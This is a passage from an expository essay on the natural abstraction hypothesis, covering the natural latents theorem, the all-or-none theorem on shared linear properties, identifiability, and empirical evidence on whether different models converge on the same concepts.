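Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same joint probabilities to X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, each of which makes X1 and X2 conditionally independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ_A is a natural latent if and only if it is a function of Λ_B whichever such latent Bob uses.

In the exact case, if Λ_A is redundant, then Λ_A = φ1(X1) = φ2(X2). Given Λ_B, X1 and X2 are independent, so φ1(X1) and φ2(X2) are too. Both equal Λ_A, so Λ_A is independent of itself given Λ_B, which is possible only if it is constant for each value of Λ_B. Λ_B therefore determines Λ_A.

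For the converse, suppose Λ_A is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could use X1 or X2 as his latent, since each of them mediates, so Λ_A must be a function of X1 and also of X2, which is redundancy.

The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Λ_A, so it also applies to single concepts. In the page example, the page's language is a function of any latent that fully explains the connection between the paragraphs, although the language alone is not a natural latent. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

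The result also holds with small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of entropy. In their example, Carol considers every bias of a coin equally likely and flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The majority result is nearly always the same in both batches. After seeing one batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly because the coin might be almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

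### Comparison with the all-or-none theorem

| | All-or-none theorem | Natural latents theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Two next-token predictors with the same vocabulary | Two Bayesian agents with any generative models |
| Held equal | Every next-token probability after every context | The joint distribution of two observed parts |
| Further conditions | The property concerns only the effective subspaces | Both latents mediate, and Alice's is redundant |
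| What matches | The parts of the vectors that affect predictions, with their linear properties | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's |
| Up to which transformation | An invertible matrix | Any function, or any invertible function if both latents are natural |

Because of the difference in the last row, the natural latents theorem does not imply that learners share linear properties. Let a be 1 if the page is in English and −1 if it is in Italian, and let b be 1 for cooking and −1 for sport. If Alice's latent is (a, b) and Bob's is (a, ab), both are natural, because Bob can recover b by multiplying his two coordinates. But a linear probe cannot multiply coordinates, so it cannot read the topic b from Bob's latent.

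A function between two latents may also be useless in practice because it is too hard to compute. *Natural Abstractions* notes that information theory ignores how hard a representation is to decode. A scrambled copy of a variable can contain all the information in the original even if no feasible computation can unscramble it. The all-or-none theorem gives a more practical translation because multiplying by a matrix is easy.

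We can apply both theorems to the same case by taking the context as X1 and the next token as X2. The embedding f(x) mediates between them, because the next-token probabilities depend on the context only through f(x). But the embedding is not redundant, because the next token does not determine it, so it is not a natural latent. Bob could use the next token itself as his latent, and Alice's embedding cannot be computed from that. The all-or-none theorem avoids this problem because both models must compute their representations from the context.

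Suppose a learner with any architecture computes a state z(x) from the context and uses only that state to make the same predictions as a next-token predictor. Its state then determines every log-ratio, and the log-ratios determine P_M f(x), the part of the predictor's embedding that affects predictions. So P_M f(x) is a function of z(x). If the learner is also a next-token predictor, the softmax formula makes this relation linear.

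### From shared linear properties to natural concepts

One might argue for the natural abstraction hypothesis as follows. Models that make the same predictions share linear properties. Some of these properties correspond to human concepts, so different learners arrive at the same human concepts. The best explanation is that the world favors those concepts.

The theorems support the first step of this argument. Agreement within the effective subspaces follows from the predictions alone, so it does not depend on the particular training run.

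But the theorems assume one vocabulary and one distribution, while the hypothesis concerns learners that observe different things. A language model and a robot with only a camera don't predict the same variables, so their predictions cannot be equal. Neither theorem justifies the argument's step from learners that agree on all their predictions to learners in general.

The all-or-none theorem also doesn't depend on meaning. As Marconato and colleagues point out, it covers random strings as well as words. If someone generated an artificial language from a table of random numbers, all perfect next-token predictors for it would share their linear properties within the effective subspaces, even though the language wouldn't describe anything. The natural latents theorem has the same limitation. If two otherwise unrelated pages carry the same random serial number, that number is a natural latent.

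If models share linear properties because their predictions are equal, this is not evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since they would share those properties whether or not the hypothesis were true. When real models share linear properties even though their predictions are only nearly equal, the cause could be the training method or the statistics of the text.

The all-or-none theorem also does not show that concepts are discrete, because it matches every direction in one model with a direction in the other. If one model has directions for a gear's speed and its temperature, an equivalent model has counterparts of both, and of every mixture of the two. The theorem gives no reason to call two of these directions concepts and the rest mixtures. In 2023, *Natural Abstractions* found no theorem in Wentworth's program that established discreteness. The natural latents theorem does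 not establish it either, since (a, b) and (a, ab) are equally natural. Peng and colleagues' atomic features would single out particular directions, but their theory assumes that the model's vectors are sparse sums of such features.

Even if a translation is guaranteed, the two learners may not use the same concept. If Bob's latent is the full text of the first paragraph, Alice can compute the language from it, but Bob may have no separate variable for language. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners will tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest variables that mediate and the largest that are redundant. A learner with limited capacity would favor small mediators, and one with unreliable inputs would favor redundant variables. They expect this on intuitive grounds but have not proved it.

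### Agreement between runs and agreement with the source

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if all optimal training runs produce the same representation, and structurally identifiable if those runs all recover the hidden variables that generated the data. Both definitions hold up to a simple class of transformations and a small error.

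Structural identifiability is the stronger property. If every run comes within ε of a rotated copy of the true variables, any two runs come within 2ε of rotated copies of each other. The converse fails, because runs can be close to each other without being close to the true variables. For example, if every text in a training set described whales as fish, all the optimal models would predict "fish" in the same contexts and could represent whales in the same way.

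The all-or-none theorem compares models only with each other, so it is a result about statistical identifiability. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs structural identifiability, because Wentworth's convergence claim is that many kinds of learners arrive at the same summaries of the physical world. Human-compatibility adds the requirement that these summaries match people's concepts.

Proving structural identifiability requires assumptions about the source of the data. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume that the hidden concepts they recover generate the text. Nelson and colleagues study autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs perfectly. They assume that the true factors are independent and do not follow a normal distribution, and that the process turning factors into data is smooth and nearly preserves distances. Under these assumptions, they prove that independent component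 analysis (ICA), which looks for the most independent directions in a set of vectors, approximately recovers the factors up to their order and signs.

This result comes closer to discreteness because it singles out individual directions. Nelson and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images for which they knew the true factors. One score measures the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. ICA raised this score from 0.39 to 0.65 for ordinary autoencoders, while the best specialized model scored 0.59.

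The method worked less well on a language model. Matching single coordinates one to one between the two training runs of Pythia-160M left an average error of 21.9%, compared with 15% for the best rigid motion. Applying ICA to each run before matching left 20.2%, so it closed only a quarter of the gap. Even a perfect match would have shown only statistical identifiability, because nobody knows the true factors behind the text.

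### What evidence would count?

Human text may give every language model the same human concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's post observes that a system that has to predict English captions has an incentive to learn the concepts of English. Those concepts may come from the structure of the world, as the hypothesis says, but language models are not independent evidence for this because they learn from people's descriptions. Agreement between learners is therefore weaker evidence about the world when they have other things in common, such as training text.

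| Learners that agree | Explanations other than the structure of the world |
|---|---|
| Two training runs on the same text | Equal predictions, architecture, human text |
| Different architectures trained on similar text | Similar predictions, human text |
| A language model and an image model | People's choice of what to describe and photograph |
| Learners without human-made data | The researchers' choice of task and measurements |

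Architecture alone can make language models substantially similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1. Language models with random weights scored 0.864, and trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics rather than a common model of reality. The scores show that such comparisons need an untrained baseline, but not that trained models lack common concepts, because two networks can become less similar overall while both learn the same few distinctions.

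Shared word statistics could also explain why models share linear properties. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), concepts from the same topic formed robust clusters in three of four models, but synonyms with quite different wording did so in only one, Mistral. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together, although the paper leaves the question open.

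Comparisons between text and image models are more informative. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that these models become more alike as they grow, converging on a shared statistical model of reality (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Picozzi found that two language models and an image model trained without language ranked distances between concepts in partly the same order, with a correlation of 0.39. Controlling for how often words occur together in text left 84% of this association, so word co-occurrence explains little of it. The association may still partly reflect human choices, because people chose what to photograph.

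Researchers disagree about how strong this kind of evidence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and modalities overwhelming, but asks what the models are converging toward. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original analysis used small datasets in which each image had only one matching text. In realistic data, many texts fit one image and many images fit one text, and image and language models can organize them differently. An image model might place a photograph of a dog on a beach near photographs of other beaches, while a language model places its caption near captions about other dogs.

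Learners may agree in some respects without sharing linear properties. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves, for a simple class of models, that learners with different contrastive training objectives agree on the order of distances but differ in geometry. For example, suppose three points lie on a line in one model, with distances 1, 1 and 2. If another model replaces each distance with its square root, the distances become 1, 1 and about 1.41, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle. The order is the same, but no invertible matrix maps three points on a line to the corners of a triangle.

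Learners trained without human-made data would provide the best test. *Natural Abstractions* cites the discovery of human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. It also cites a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in which small networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task even with the same architecture and order of training data. This counts against strong forms of convergence, but not against convergence on concepts that describe the physical world.

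Human navigation provides a possible counterexample. Another commenter on Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars as they sail. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and the navigators found bird's-eye maps equally hard to follow. Both groups could find their way across the same sea, which suggests that several sets of concepts can be useful for one task. The commenter who raised the point about captions distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". Only the stronger one implies that an AI system would use the same concepts as people.

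Wentworth plans to simulate physical systems, compute which information matters far away, and check whether trained models learn it. A newsletter summary in the comments describes an early test on a random network of linearly related variables, in which two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This result supports abstractability in that system, but it doesn't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of random networks.

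The outcome of such a test can depend on how researchers divide the system into parts, a problem that *Natural Abstractions* illustrates with two particles. Suppose that their center of mass is equally likely to be at −2 or 2, and that the first particle's position minus the second's is independently −1 or 1, also with equal probability. The particles are then at (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5), (−1.5, −2.5) or (−2.5, −1.5). Either particle's position determines the whole state, so both bits of information are redundant. But the center of mass and the difference between the positions describe the same system, and these two variables are independent, so they share no information. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division into X1 and X2, much as the all-or-none theorem assumes a shared vocabulary.

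A stronger experiment would train several learners with different architectures and sensors on the same simulated physical world. Researchers could then fit linear maps between the learners' representations, and repeat this in a simulated world of the same size with randomly chosen laws. The hypothesis would gain support if the learners shared the same few directions in the physical world, if those directions matched quantities such as speed and temperature rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, and if this agreement were much weaker in the random world.
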